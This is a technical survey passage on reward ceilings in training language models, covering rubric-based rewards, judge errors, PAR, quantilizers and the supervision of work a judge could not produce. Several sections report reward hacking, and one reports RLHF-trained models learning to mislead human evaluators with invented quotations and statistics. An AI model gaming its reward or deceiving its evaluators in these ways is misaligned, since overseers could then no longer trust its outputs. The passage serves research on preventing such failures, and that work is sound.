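Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, measured how often rubric scores stop distinguishing between answers. They trained a Qwen3-8B model in alternating phases of fixed length to answer prompts and to write rubrics, and tested five checkpoints on the same 100 prompts. At the checkpoints through step 800, 27 to 32 per cent of the prompts had answers that all received the same reward. That share rose to 44 per cent at step 1,000. The model's average score on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 between steps 500 and 1,000.

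The scores became identical even though the model kept learning to write new rubrics. The final rise from 29 to 44 per cent is somewhat uncertain because, with only 100 prompts, it is about twice its standard error. The share of rubrics in a valid format also fell from 95 to 82 per cent between the last two checkpoints, which may explain part of the rise.

A larger sample from a later run gives better evidence that the cause is a ceiling. Among groups with identical rewards, 95.5 per cent had every answer at 0.8 or higher. Only 2.2 per cent had every answer at 0.2 or lower, so the rubrics were almost never too hard.

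### An easy rubric or identical answers

Answers can get identical rewards because the rubric is too easy or because the answers really are alike. A better rubric helps only in the first case. Chen and colleagues' method, RACE, tries to distinguish the two for each group of answers:

1. It flags the group if the rewards have a very small standard deviation or most pairs of answers are tied.
2. It measures how varied the answers are, using the share of three-word sequences that are distinct and the average distance between numerical representations of the answers' meaning.
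3. If both measures are low, it treats the answers as near copies and ignores the group. Otherwise it attributes the problem to the rubric and saves the highest- and lowest-scoring answers.

The policy learns only from groups that weren't flagged. When many groups have high, nearly equal scores, training switches to writing rubrics. A rubric then earns a reward for making a fixed judge model score the two saved answers further apart while keeping their original order.

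After 500 policy updates, RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for alternating in fixed phases and 71.0 for unchanging rubrics written by GPT-4.1. When the policy also trained on the flagged groups, the average fell to 70.8. But RACE didn't remove the ceiling. In about 24.5 per cent of groups, all the rewards were still identical, with no upward trend, and the average spread of rewards within a group shrank from 0.073 to 0.064.

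The method also has two weaknesses. First, when answers differ in wording and meaning but are equally good, RACE trains the rubric writer to find a difference in quality that doesn't exist. Second, the order of the saved answers comes from the rubric that could barely separate them. If that order is wrong, RACE trains the rubric writer to make the mistake larger. Most of the eight benchmarks have definite answers, so they don't show how much these weaknesses matter for research reports.

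### Replacing criteria that every output meets

*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces a criterion only when every current output gets full credit for it. It keeps criteria that every output fails, because these may describe something the policy still has to learn. To replace a criterion, GPT-5.4 compares the current outputs and writes a new one about a remaining difference between them. The judge then scores the same outputs again before the update.

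Tian and colleagues trained a Qwen3-4B model to write video scripts. Its average score was 63.7 before training, 72.0 after training with fixed rubrics, and 75.8 when replacement criteria penalized flaws in the current scripts. Replacement criteria that rewarded a desirable quality raised the score only to 74.0. They also adapted two earlier methods that can change criteria even when those criteria still separate the outputs. Both did worse than the corresponding fixed rubrics, so replacing criteria too freely can discard useful ones.

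*RuACT* (2026) splits a criterion that every output meets into as many as three finer ones, and keeps only those that some outputs meet and others don't. The new criteria share the old one's weight. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) instead instructs the model that writes the rubric to avoid criteria that all candidates will soon meet.

### Problems the model has come to solve every time

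Rewards for checked answers reach their ceiling one problem at a time, as the model masters each one. Yang and colleagues, who added wrong solutions to groups of right ones, also looked for newly mastered problems during training. By step 80, the model was solving another 443 problems every time. They added these to the set that received wrong solutions, and accuracy on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 22.1 to 32.7 per cent.

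The wrong solutions had to contain real mistakes. Changing only the final answer of a correct solution also creates a difference in reward, but it penalizes sound reasoning. Training on solutions altered this way lowered the larger model's average score from 35.8 to 33.4.

The method also worked when the model had reached the ceiling on only some of the problems. When those problems made up 40 per cent of the training data, it raised the average from 38.0 to 39.8. A developer therefore doesn't have to discard a problem as soon as the model masters it.

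### Rubric Response Theory

Even before a rubric reaches its ceiling, many of its criteria may be uninformative. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) found that 52 to 81 per cent of criteria got the same verdict for every output in a group, depending on the data and the model. Its method, Rubric Response Theory, treats criteria as test questions and directs the judge to the most informative ones.

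Each criterion has a difficulty $b$, as in the Rasch model, and a discrimination $a$, which sets how steeply the chance of meeting it rises with quality. An output of quality $z$ meets it with probability

$$P=\Phi\big(a(z-b)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the Rasch model's. A network predicts both numbers from the text of the prompt and the criterion, so it can handle new criteria, and can learn from the judge's verdicts during training.

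The reward is the estimate of $z$ that best explains all of an output's verdicts, assuming quality is normally distributed. Two outputs with the same number of points can therefore get different rewards if they meet different criteria.

The information that a verdict gives about quality is

$$I=\frac{a^2\,\phi\big(a(z-b)\big)^2}{P(1-P)},$$

where $\phi$ is the normal density. With equal discrimination, a criterion that outputs meet 99 per cent of the time gives about one-ninth as much information as one they meet half the time. As in an adaptive test, the training program picks the criterion with the most information about the whole group, has the judge apply it to every output, updates the estimates of quality and then picks the next.

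Yazdani and colleagues tested this with a Qwen3.5-4B model and four sets of rubrics. The model trained with ordinary GRPO on all the criteria met an average of 73.4 per cent of them. Rubric Response Theory came within 0.1 points of this using half the criteria in training. Using a random half lowered ordinary GRPO's result by 2.3 points. In the medical and science data, choosing half the criteria cut judging time by about half and total training time by about a quarter.

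Rubric Response Theory reached 74.6 per cent with full judging, and halving the criteria lowered that by a little over one point. Its advantage over ordinary GRPO on this model made up for the loss. On two other models it had almost no advantage with full judging, so halving the criteria there might lower the result. Each figure comes from a single training run.

Choosing among criteria can't help once every output meets all of them.

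### Why differences in score can't reveal a level

A developer can also keep all the criteria but give less weight to those on which the policy already scores near the maximum. In *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a judge reads outputs in pairs and scores each output from 0 to 10 on every criterion. The method averages the scores on each criterion, counting the best-rewarded outputs more heavily, and divides by 10 to get the criterion's saturation $P$. It then multiplies the criterion's weight by roughly $(1-P)^2$ and rescales all the weights to keep their total the same. Before rescaling, a criterion averaging 9 keeps 1 per cent of its weight, while one averaging 4 keeps 36 per cent.

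The policy's reward is based on the difference between two outputs' weighted totals, which the training program records as a narrow or clear win or loss. This difference doesn't show whether the scores are saturated, so saturation has to be detected from the scores themselves.

To prove this, let two outputs have scores $s_i$ and $s_j$ on a criterion, and add the same number $c$ to both:

$$(s_i+c)-(s_j+c)=s_i-s_j.$$

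If the same change applies to every output, the differences stay the same, and so do the wins, losses and rewards calculated from them, but $P$ rises by $c/10$. The same differences are therefore compatible with two levels of saturation, and no formula that uses only the differences can give the right answer for both.

For example, scores of 2 and 3 differ by the same amount as scores of 8 and 9, but the outputs have about 75 per cent of the scale left to gain in the first case and about 15 per cent in the second. Focal Reward's multiplier on the criterion's weight would be about 25 times larger in the first case.

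A large difference between two scores gives some information about how good the outputs are. If the difference is 9 points, the better output scored at least 9. But if the difference is 1, the better output could have any score from 1 to 10, so differences reveal least when the scores are close. Win rates have the same limitation, because two equally good models each win half their comparisons whether their reports are useless or excellent.

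Across three Qwen models, Focal Reward's average scores were 1.4 to 2.5 points higher than the best fixed-weight method's. On general tasks with the smallest model, the pass rate on initially hard criteria was 47.4 per cent, compared with 39.2 per cent under fixed weights, while the pass rate on easy criteria was almost the same under both. The benefit depended on updating the weights. When Huang and colleagues calculated them once at the start and froze them, the average score was no better than with equal weights.

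A generous judge can make a criterion look exhausted when it isn't. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which uses a similar method to balance rewards for correctness, length and format, warns of the opposite error: the unused part of a scale may not be achievable. If some questions have no known answer, for instance, a model may never score above 80 per cent for correctness, however much weight the developer gives that reward.

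### Full marks for criteria that outputs don't meet

A high rubric score can also come from the judge's mistakes. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports training a Qwen3-8B model on HealthBench with small judge models. The model's reward rose while a panel of stronger judges found that it met fewer of the criteria. The small judges gave some of the credit for information that the answers didn't contain. In such a case, the policy may seem to be approaching the criterion ceiling while getting further from it.

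A rubric can reward poor answers even when each criterion is judged correctly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classified 12,956 criteria and found that about 90 per cent of the weight was for things an answer should include. A policy can earn this credit by listing facts and adding standard disclaimers. It is much harder to write criteria for every way an answer could mislead the reader. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that if each criterion has a fixed value, a policy can earn credit for the easy ones and ignore the one that matters. It proposes grouping related criteria and giving credit only when an output meets the whole group.

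### Who can write harder criteria

Unlike comparisons, criteria give a developer a level that keeps its meaning as models improve and a point at which to stop. If a report needs five sources, the developer can see that three are too few and that a sixth is unnecessary. A 99 per cent win rate over a frozen copy doesn't show whether a report falls short of what is needed or already has enough.

Comparisons against a reference model are easier to extend than rubrics, because a developer can save a newer copy of the model as the reference without describing what a better report would look like. When the policy meets every criterion in a rubric, a person or model has to write a harder one, which requires some idea of what better work contains.

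In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, the trained policy scored 3 to 4 points lower when o3-mini wrote the rubrics without reference answers than when it had them. The reference answers showed o3-mini what to look for, but a developer whose policy already writes better answers than any available reference doesn't have that help.

This problem has not yet arisen in RARE, because GPT-5.4 wrote the new criteria and the trained policies were much weaker. The best of them scored 75.8 on a test where the older GPT-5 scored 89.5. The experiment shows that a strong model can keep finding faults in a much weaker model's work. RACE is a closer test, because the same model wrote both the answers and the rubrics. The model improved, but about a quarter of its groups still had identical rewards.

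Some tasks avoid the problem because checking is much easier than doing. A developer can set harder programming problems without being able to solve them, as long as the tests are reliable, and a proof checker can verify a proof that its developers could not have found. Some criteria also have no practical maximum. A reward for how fast a program runs is criterion-referenced, but it can keep rising long after the program passes all its tests.

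For a research report, the developer may have neither a reliable test nor a useful measurement like speed. When two reports meet every criterion, a judge can still read both and say which is better. This makes the reward norm-referenced again, but the judge only has to recognize the better report, not describe it in advance.

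## When a ceiling in the reward is useful

The ceilings described so far were side effects that hid real improvements, but developers sometimes add one on purpose. When two reports both meet every criterion, a judge may recognize the better one or may just prefer the longer one. If the judge prefers the longer one, a reward that keeps rising teaches the policy to write longer and longer reports, much as the model that learned to prefer three headings to two ended up writing 81.

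### Unreliable scores at the top

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained small models with PPO until they exploited the reward model. One model, asked to help with slides on chip design in aerospace and defence, strung technical and aerospace terms together into near-nonsense. Another praised Caribbean beaches and resorts at length when asked to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas, but never compared the prices.

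The reward model estimates how often an answer would beat a reference answer. Fu and colleagues also compared these estimates with the verdicts of a separate judge, DeepSeek-V3. The estimates tracked the verdicts up to about 0.8. Above that, a higher estimate was a much weaker sign of a better answer.

Language models that rate one answer at a time have a related problem. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models on 5,000 prompts. The preferred answers often got more than 8 out of 10, but the rejected ones scored only slightly lower.

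Even an accurate score can give too much weight to small improvements. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two answers, one that beats a good reference answer 99 per cent of the time and one that beats it 99.9 per cent of the time. A reader would hardly notice the difference. If the reward is the Bradley–Terry score, training multiplies the probability of the second answer relative to the first by about ten when $\beta=1$ and by about ten billion when $\beta=0.1$. Wang and colleagues instead reward the logarithm of the chance of beating the reference, which reduces the two factors to about 1.01 and 1.09.

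### Preference as Reward

Fu and colleagues' method, Preference as Reward (PAR), subtracts the score of a reference answer from the score of the policy's answer and applies a sigmoid, an S-shaped function:

$$r_{\text{PAR}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-r_{\text{ref}})}}.$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, PAR's reward is the probability that an answer beats the reference answer, so PAR in effect uses a reward with a maximum of 1 instead of the unlimited score. With several reference answers, PAR averages the probabilities of beating each one.

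The slope of the reward determines how much the policy gains from a small improvement. For PAR, the slope is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of winning, so it falls as item information does.

| Score minus reference score | Slope of the raw score | Slope of Wang and colleagues' reward | Slope of PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

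The two transformed rewards flatten at almost the same rate well above the reference. Below it, Wang and colleagues' reward keeps nearly its full slope, so training focuses on improving the worst answers. They also set the reference higher, at the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores for helpfulness. PAR uses the starting model's ordinary answers as its reference, so training begins where PAR's slope is steepest.

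The sigmoid only partly limits the influence of unreliable scores. When the chance of winning is 0.8, where Fu and colleagues found that the estimates became less trustworthy, the slope is still 64 per cent of its maximum.

Another reason Fu and colleagues limited the reward is that very large rewards destabilize the critic, the network PPO uses to predict rewards. The critic's bad predictions then cause excessive changes in the policy.

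### The Gemma2-2B experiment

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with a reward model that ranked about 70 per cent of test pairs correctly. The table gives length-corrected win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2 after one pass through the training data.

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running average | 0.0% |
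| Wang and colleagues' reward | 47.6% |
| Score from a reward model with the averaged parameters of five | 60.7% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

With the raw score, the reward kept rising while the answers got worse and grew to more than twice the length of the starting model's. Clipping probably failed because its limits rise with the running average, so the reward has no fixed ceiling. Wang and colleagues' reward has a fixed ceiling, but training on it still left the model slightly worse than at the start. That reward has no lower limit, which may have made it harder for the critic to predict.

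During a second pass through the data, PAR's win rate stayed high, while those of the two next-best methods declined. One reference answer per prompt worked about as well as ten.

### Where the benefit was smaller

The gap between 70.8 and 0.1 per cent comes from comparing the models after the raw-score run had collapsed. Fu and colleagues found that PAR had only a limited effect on the best win rate reached during training. Its main advantage is that it gives the developer more time to stop training before the model gets worse. A levelling-off of the reward is a useful sign that it is time to stop.

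The benefit also depended on the model and the training algorithm. Fu and colleagues ran tests on another dialogue data set, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. Under A2C, which trains a critic, Gemma2-2B's final win rate was 74 per cent with PAR and 40 per cent with the raw score. Under GRPO, which has no critic, Llama3.1-8B finished at about 62 per cent with PAR and 52 per cent with the raw score, and both runs showed signs of reward hacking. DPO did better than both on Llama, at about 74 per cent. Qwen3-4B-Base under GRPO did slightly better with the raw score (84 per cent) than with PAR (81 per cent).

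Fu and colleagues attribute the smaller effect under GRPO to its lack of a critic. Another likely reason is that GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which again enlarges the differences that the sigmoid reduced at the top of the scale.

### How errors at the top affect the outcome

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much damage a judge's errors do in different parts of the ranking. The derivation starts from the best policy for a quantile reward. Let $u$ be an output's quantile in the judge's ranking of the starting model's outputs, and $t(u)$ its quantile in the true ranking. Suppose the judge's only errors are in how it orders outputs, and there are no ties, so $u$ and $t(u)$ are both uniform between 0 and 1.

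The best policy has density $e^{u/\beta}/Z$ at the judge's quantile $u$, with $Z=\beta(e^{1/\beta}-1)$. This density is the same whether the judge is right or wrong, so the KL divergence is too. The true win rate is the average true quantile:

$$w_{\text{true}}=\frac1Z\int_0^1 t(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du.$$

An accurate judge has $t(u)=u$, so the loss from the judge's errors is

$$\frac1Z\int_0^1 \big(u-t(u)\big)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du.$$

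The exponential gives errors near the top much more weight. With $\beta=0.1$, an error at the top counts 148 times as much as one of the same size at the median. As $\beta$ falls and the policy moves further from the starting model, even more of the weight falls on errors near the top.

The table applies the formula to an accurate judge and two bad ones. One bad judge reverses the order of the best tenth of outputs and ranks the rest correctly. The other ranks the best tenth correctly and reverses the order of the rest.

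| $\beta$ | KL divergence (nats) | Accurate judge | Best tenth reversed | All but the best tenth reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| 0.01 | 3.6 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 5.9 | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.999 |

Early in training, when the policy is still close to the starting model, the judge needs to rank ordinary outputs correctly. Later, only its ranking of the best outputs matters. If the judge ranks the best tenth of outputs in reverse order, the true win rate peaks at about 0.925 and then declines, although the judge's scores keep rising.

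In this calculation, "top" means the outputs the judge ranks highest, which may include terrible ones such as the nonsense about aerospace. If the judge ranks the worst outputs first, the true win rate can fall towards zero.

### Rubrics refined on great answers

Zhang and colleagues then tried to improve the judge where it matters most according to the theorem. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, read a pair of answers, and revised the rubric to capture the differences between them. Both answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a good model, in one version and from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro in another. In one medical case, two great answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a requirement for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer met.

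Zhang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B-Base on each set of rubrics. The table shows the trained models' win rates against Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size, in three domains. The general domain has two sets of prompts.

| Rubric | General, selected prompts | General, LMArena prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt only | 31.3% | 29.7% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
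| Refined on one good pair | 33.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined on one great pair | 36.8% | 33.1% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined on four great pairs | 38.7% | 34.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Refined on four great pairs from varied models | 39.7% | 35.1% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

Great pairs beat good ones in every column, but the 0.3-point difference on the LMArena prompts could easily be chance. Four great pairs produced a clearer gain over a single good pair. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so the win rates show only that the policy learned GPT-4.1's preferences. Scores also rose on HealthBench, which uses doctors' criteria, from 29.1 per cent with one good pair to 31.6 with one great pair and 35.1 with four varied great pairs.

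Refining the rubrics improved their accuracy mainly on high-quality answers. On pairs of answers from Qwen3-8B, the original rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's choice 40.3 per cent of the time, and rubrics refined on four pairs of great answers agreed 49.2 per cent of the time. Both figures count ties as errors, so the refined rubrics still either tied or chose the wrong answer in about half of the pairs. In longer training runs, refinement delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it.

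### Flattening the reward or refining the judge

Both approaches treat the outputs with the highest scores as the source of danger. PAR reduces the added reward for scoring even higher, while Zhang and colleagues try to make higher scores correspond to better outputs. Which approach is better depends on whether anyone can make the judge rank the highest-scoring outputs correctly.

Suppose a developer gives every output in the judge's top tenth the same reward and uses a very small $\beta$. The policy then chooses evenly from the top tenth, and the formula for the true win rate gives about 95 per cent, however the judge would have ordered those outputs. Without the ceiling, the win rate would approach 100 per cent if the judge's order was right, 95 per cent if it was random and 90 per cent if it was reversed. The ceiling therefore lowers the win rate only when the judge's order is better than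 chance, because it then discards useful information.

Refining the judge has limits too. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured the share of newly earned rubric credit that a panel of three stronger judges unanimously found undeserved. During medical training, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent with the weak judge GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. They report that even with the stronger judge in training, judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers overall.

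Collecting more comparisons improves the model only slowly. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the achievable improvement grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. If $M$ is the limiting factor, doubling the improvement achieved with 10,000 comparisons would take roughly $10{,}000^4$, or $10^{16}$, comparisons. Asking people to compare the best outputs is therefore more promising than collecting more comparisons of ordinary ones. Developers can also combine several reward models, but *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that reward hacking persists if the models make the same errors.

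### Measuring true quality at the top

To decide between the two remedies, a developer can have the current policy write many outputs per prompt, rank them by the judge's score, and assess their true quality independently, for example with hidden tests or experts. The developer can then check how average true quality changes as the score increases among the highest-scoring outputs. If quality keeps rising, the judge can still guide training. If it levels off, the judge's scores no longer separate better outputs from worse ones, and if it falls, training for a higher reward makes the policy worse.

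In the last two cases, the developer can refine the judge and rank the same outputs again. If true quality now rises with the score all the way to the top, the refined judge can replace the old one. If it doesn't, the developer can put a ceiling on the reward at the score where true quality stops rising.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) use this kind of measurement for best-of-$n$ sampling in *Whether or Where?*. With $n=64$, nearly half of the selected outputs come from the top 1 per cent of scores, so a judge can look accurate on average and still select badly. They prove that increasing $n$ can lower true quality only if the curve of true quality against score rank falls somewhere.

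Random errors in the reward needn't make true quality fall as the score rises. If the errors follow a normal distribution and don't depend on quality, a higher score always indicates a better output on average, and a ceiling would discard useful information. If they follow a Laplace distribution, in which large errors are more common, true quality levels off above the average. It falls back to the average at the most extreme scores only if extreme errors are more common still, as in Student's t-distribution.

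Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 outputs per prompt. They compared the average correctness of the four highest-scoring outputs with that of all 32. The top four did worse in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of them in programming. In one of these, the highest-scoring of 32 programs was correct 16.5 percentage points less often than one chosen at random. For the six combinations, using separate data to choose $n$, the number of outputs to select from, raised correctness by 9.2 points on average compared with always using 32. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where such a limit would help almost as well as the top-four comparison did.

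Serious failures at the top were therefore rare, but this was a mild test. Best-of-32 sampling moves only about 2.5 nats from the starting model, and a sample of 32 gives little information about outputs beyond the top 3 per cent. The top four could also be better than average even if true quality were already falling among them. A developer training a policy for longer would need to repeat the measurement as the policy changes.

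### Quantilizers

A win rate counts a disastrous report the same as any other loss. If one disaster matters more than thousands of small improvements, a developer may want a ceiling even when the judge is usually right. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) provides one. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes it as choosing at random from the top few per cent of some distribution of actions, such as those a person would be likely to take.

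A quantilizer starts from a trusted policy that chooses action $a$ with probability $D(a)$. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the best fraction $q$, and chooses among them in proportion to their original probabilities. Those probabilities add up to $q$, so the quantilizer divides them by $q$ to make them add up to 1. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as probable as before. If $c(a)\ge 0$ is the harm an action causes, then

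$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a D(a)\,c(a),$$

where $Q(a)$ is the quantilizer's probability of choosing $a$. The expected harm is at most $1/q$ times the trusted policy's, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

Suppose one in 100,000 of a trusted model's reports contains a dangerous mistake that the judge doesn't notice. With $q=0.01$, the quantilizer chooses at random from the top 1 per cent of reports. In the worst case, all the dangerous reports are in that group, and the quantilizer chooses one of them once in every 1,000 choices on average. A program that always chose the highest-scoring report could choose a dangerous one every time.

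If the judge ranks the reports correctly, the quantilizer wins 99.5 per cent of comparisons with the trusted model's reports. Best-of-100 sampling also makes no report more than 100 times as probable as it is under the trusted model, but wins only 99.0 per cent. Taylor proved that no method with the same limit on probabilities achieves a higher expected score than the quantilizer.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when the guarantee fails. The guarantee requires a limit on how much better an action can be than its score suggests. Without that limit, the trusted policy could cause great harms that are offset on average by great benefits, and the quantilizer might keep the harms and lose the benefits. In that case, only imitating the trusted policy has a guarantee.

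Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. One task rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, when the real aim was to move forward without falling. In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better than programs trained to maximize the score. They clearly beat plain imitation in the robot task, with $q=0.01$, but did somewhat worse than it in the other two.

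Choosing $q$ is also difficult. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the limit on harm from 10 times the trusted policy's to 100 times. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that performance may seem to improve as $q$ falls until the system suddenly fails, and raises the question of where a trusted policy would come from. Repeated choices weaken the guarantee. If a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ chooses each of three steps separately, a harmful sequence can become a million times as probable as under the trusted policy.

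The drawback of this safety is that the quantilizer can't go beyond the trusted policy's own best work. It treats all the reports in the top 1 per cent alike, so a brilliant report that the trusted policy would write once in a million attempts appears at most once in 10,000, and one that the trusted policy would never write doesn't appear at all. A developer could make the quantilizer the new trusted policy and repeat the process, but after two rounds with $q=0.01$ the limit on harm is 10,000 times the original policy's harm. In the example, as many as one report in ten could then contain a dangerous mistake.

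## Supervising work that the judge could not produce

A quantilizer stops at a trusted policy's best work, but developers of the strongest models want diagnoses, proofs and research that no person could have produced. Whoever judges such work has to assess something they couldn't have done themselves.

### Human experts as the norm group

Suppose a developer asks 100 economists to write a report on the same question, and a panel ranks a model's report among theirs. While the model writes like an average economist, its percentile rises as it improves. Once its report beats all 100, it has reached the reference ceiling, and recruiting more economists won't raise that ceiling if the group already includes the best.

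The developer can compare the new model with last year's model instead. This removes that ceiling but not the judge ceiling, which limits any comparison at this level. The panel now has to choose between two reports that are both better than anything its members could write. If they can't tell which is better, the win rate stays near 50 per cent however much the model has improved.

### A model of the judge

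A small extension of the Bradley–Terry model describes how a judge can fail. The chance that the judge prefers report A to report B is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\,\Delta q\,+\,c\,\Delta s)}}.$$

Here $\Delta q$ is the quality of A minus the quality of B, and the discrimination $a$ measures how strongly the judge responds to quality. The term $\Delta s$ is the difference in surface polish, such as length, confident tone or neat layout, and $c$ measures how strongly the judge favours it. Discrimination can vary with how good the work is. An editor without medical training may easily spot a poor medical article but be unable to choose between two excellent ones.

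If two reports are equally polished, judges need about $4p(1-p)/(p-\tfrac12)^2$ independent comparisons for their preference to differ from an even split by two standard errors, where $p$ is the probability that they prefer the better report. The table assumes a quality gap of 1.

| Discrimination | Chance of preferring the better report | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 15 |
| 0.3 | 57% | 180 |
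| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1,600 |
| 0.01 | 50.25% | 160,000 |

A developer with a cheap judge model could run 1,600 comparisons, which would average out the noise but not the bias. If the worse report is one unit more polished and $c=0.2$, a judge with a discrimination of 0.1 prefers the better report only 47.5 per cent of the time. After 1,600 comparisons, the developer has fairly strong evidence for the wrong conclusion, and more comparisons would strengthen that evidence.

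The same bias affects training. Suppose a reward model learns this judge's preferences, so that a report's score is $aq+cs$. Suppose quality and polish are independent among the reference model's reports, each normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The best policy under a KL penalty then raises average quality by $a/\beta$ and average polish by $c/\beta$. The next table shows the result at a divergence of 2 nats, with $c=0.2$.

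| Discrimination | Rise in quality (standard deviations) | Rise in polish (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 1.79 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 2.00 |

As discrimination falls, training uses more of the permitted divergence to increase polish. If polished reports also tend to be worse, quality can decline while the reward rises. With a correlation of −0.6 between polish and quality and a discrimination of 0.1, average quality falls slightly.

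### When judging is easier than producing

Plans for supervising superhuman AI usually assume that judging work is easier than producing it, and this is often true. A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but checking the solution takes a minute. A reader who could not write an article can still check its quotations against their sources.

Other errors are harder to find. A reader who doesn't know the field won't notice that a report has left out the most important study. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of a million lines of extremely complicated code that people couldn't reliably judge safe or unsafe to run.

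Checking an answer can even require solving the whole problem. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) asked a judge model whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was right. A solution with a flawed step can still end in the right answer, so a judge that finds a flaw may have to work out the answer itself.

Explanations don't necessarily help the judge. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Reasoning traces and explanations led people to accept more of a model's answers. False trust was very high when the explanation only supported the answer, and lowest when people saw points both for and against it.

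An assistant's good record can also mislead people. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people discussed questions with assistants that argued for a true or a false answer. Assistants that had been helpful earlier were more persuasive than unhelpful ones, including when they argued for a false answer. There was no evidence that true claims were more persuasive than false ones.

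### Training on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. Models of human preference supplied the reward for the answers. The reward for the programs depended on passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests of their own.

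People then judged answers the models had given before and after training, with 3 minutes for each question and 10 minutes for each program. The models became barely more accurate, but people approved their answers more often.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
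| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The question-answering model had learned to support wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics. Some of the wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote, and they were harder to read than before.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original paper's code and found that the training program had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story. In the terms of the judge model, the reward model had close to zero discrimination for correctness, but it could still reward a convincing style.

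Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and full stories. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and the reward hacking disappeared. With the newer model but stories cut as in the original, accuracy hardly improved, but it didn't fall as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, and they accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

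The 2024 results are therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary training misleads people. The corrected experiment is a more useful comparison, because the policy learned to answer correctly once it and its judge had the information they needed. With superhuman work, the judge could lack that information again, since a judge who can't understand a report is in much the same position as one who never saw the story.

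### Weak supervisors and strong students

A developer can work around a weak judge by relying on what the stronger model has already learned. The stronger model may already represent the difference between true and false statements, in which case the judge's labels only have to show which distinction the developer wants. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this approach by training models from the GPT-4 family on labels from much smaller models. In delta learning, by contrast, a model learns from the difference between two weak answers.

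They measured success as the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{strong model with weak labels}-\text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong model with true labels}-\text{weak supervisor}}.$$

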